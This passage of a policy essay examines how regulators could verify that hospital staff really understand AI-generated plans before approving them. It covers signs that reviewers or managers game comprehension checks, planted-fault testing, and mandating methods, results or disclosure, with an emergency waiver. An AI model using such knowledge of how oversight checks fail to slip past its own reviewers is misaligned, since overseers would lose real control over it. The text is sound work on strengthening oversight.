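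Some patterns appear only when an inspector compares many files. Reviewers at different hospitals may give identically worded answers, which suggests a shared answer key. Reviewers may pass on the first attempt 70 per cent of the time early in the week but almost always on Friday evenings, when engineers are waiting. A hospital may record failures but never a postponed plan, in which case failing the check has no effect on whether a plan goes ahead. The most telling sign may be that a hospital allows retries but has no failed attempts on file, because staff could be saving only the last attempt.

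Managers will learn which patterns inspectors look for, and software could easily delay every approval until 25 minutes had passed. Inspectors therefore also need evidence that the hospital did not produce. They could arrive without notice, pick ten plans approved that week and ask each plan's reviewer one new question about it. Older approvals would be a poor choice because people forget what they have understood. The Dutch emergency patients lost about half the benefit of teach-back within days.

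### Requiring a method, a result or disclosure

A regulator can tell hospitals how to check understanding, set a standard that reviewers must reach, or make hospitals publish what they find. Langer and colleagues describe a similar choice for Article 14, with options ranging from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items such as whether the overseer "has received adequate training". This is cheap, but the auditor may certify oversight that doesn't work. In an experiment, researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they catch the system's errors. This tests oversight directly, but it needs specialists, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and it could need repeating whenever the AI system or the staff change.

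One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger seems too weak, because a hospital whose reviewers have all attended a course will produce a clear checklist whether or not they learned anything. Choosing some workplaces for testing at random would avoid the problem.

Their warning about vague standards is more persuasive, and it is the strongest argument for requiring a method. If the law requires effective oversight without specifying how to recognise it, almost any arrangement can count as compliant, and a company can later justify its choice as the best available. An inspector can easily establish whether a hospital set its targets in advance and used an independent examiner. But the hospital can follow every step and still ask useless questions. No experiment has yet shown which kind of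 check best predicts whether a reviewer will stop a bad plan, so a detailed method written into law now could be wrong for years. The iPLEDGE programme, for example, fixed a monthly routine of questions for patients without clear evidence that the questions prevented pregnancies.

A regulator could require a result, such as reviewers stopping 80 per cent of planted faults, and leave hospitals free to find a better method. One hospital could hardly prove that it had met this standard. If its reviewers stopped nine faults out of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. The hospital would also have a strong reason to plant obvious faults. If the regulator supplied the faults and pooled the results from 40 hospitals, with ten faults each, it could estimate the overall rate to within about four percentage points. It would learn whether human approval was protecting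 patients in general, but not which hospital to penalise.

Disclosure takes the fewest resources of the three and is the easiest to misread. Suppose one hospital reports that its reviewers pass 98 per cent of checks and another reports 75 per cent. The second may ask harder questions, and publishing only these figures would encourage it to ask easier ones. If both also had to publish how many planted faults their reviewers stopped, and the first had stopped 30 per cent and the second 70 per cent, readers would conclude that the second hospital's reviewers were doing better. The hospitals would still have to use the same set of faults for the figures to be comparable.

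Because little is known about which checks work, a regulator could start with a few requirements and apply them only to plans that contain an irreversible step or could injure someone. The hospital would have to set its targets before the check, use an examiner who doesn't answer to the reviewer, and hold the plan back until the reviewer has met every critical target. The hospital would still choose whether to use questions, explanations or predictions. All hospitals would keep the inspection file and send their planted-fault results to the regulator, which would not penalize low scores. After a few years, the regulator could compare hospitals that use different methods and decide whether to require any of them.

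Any such rule needs an exception for emergencies. If the old database started to fail on Friday night, waiting for a second check could be more dangerous than moving the records. The hospital could let a named senior doctor waive the check, record the reason and question the reviewer the next day. An inspector should then count the waivers, because 30 in a year would mean either that the hospital has a serious problem with its databases or that it is using waivers to avoid the check.
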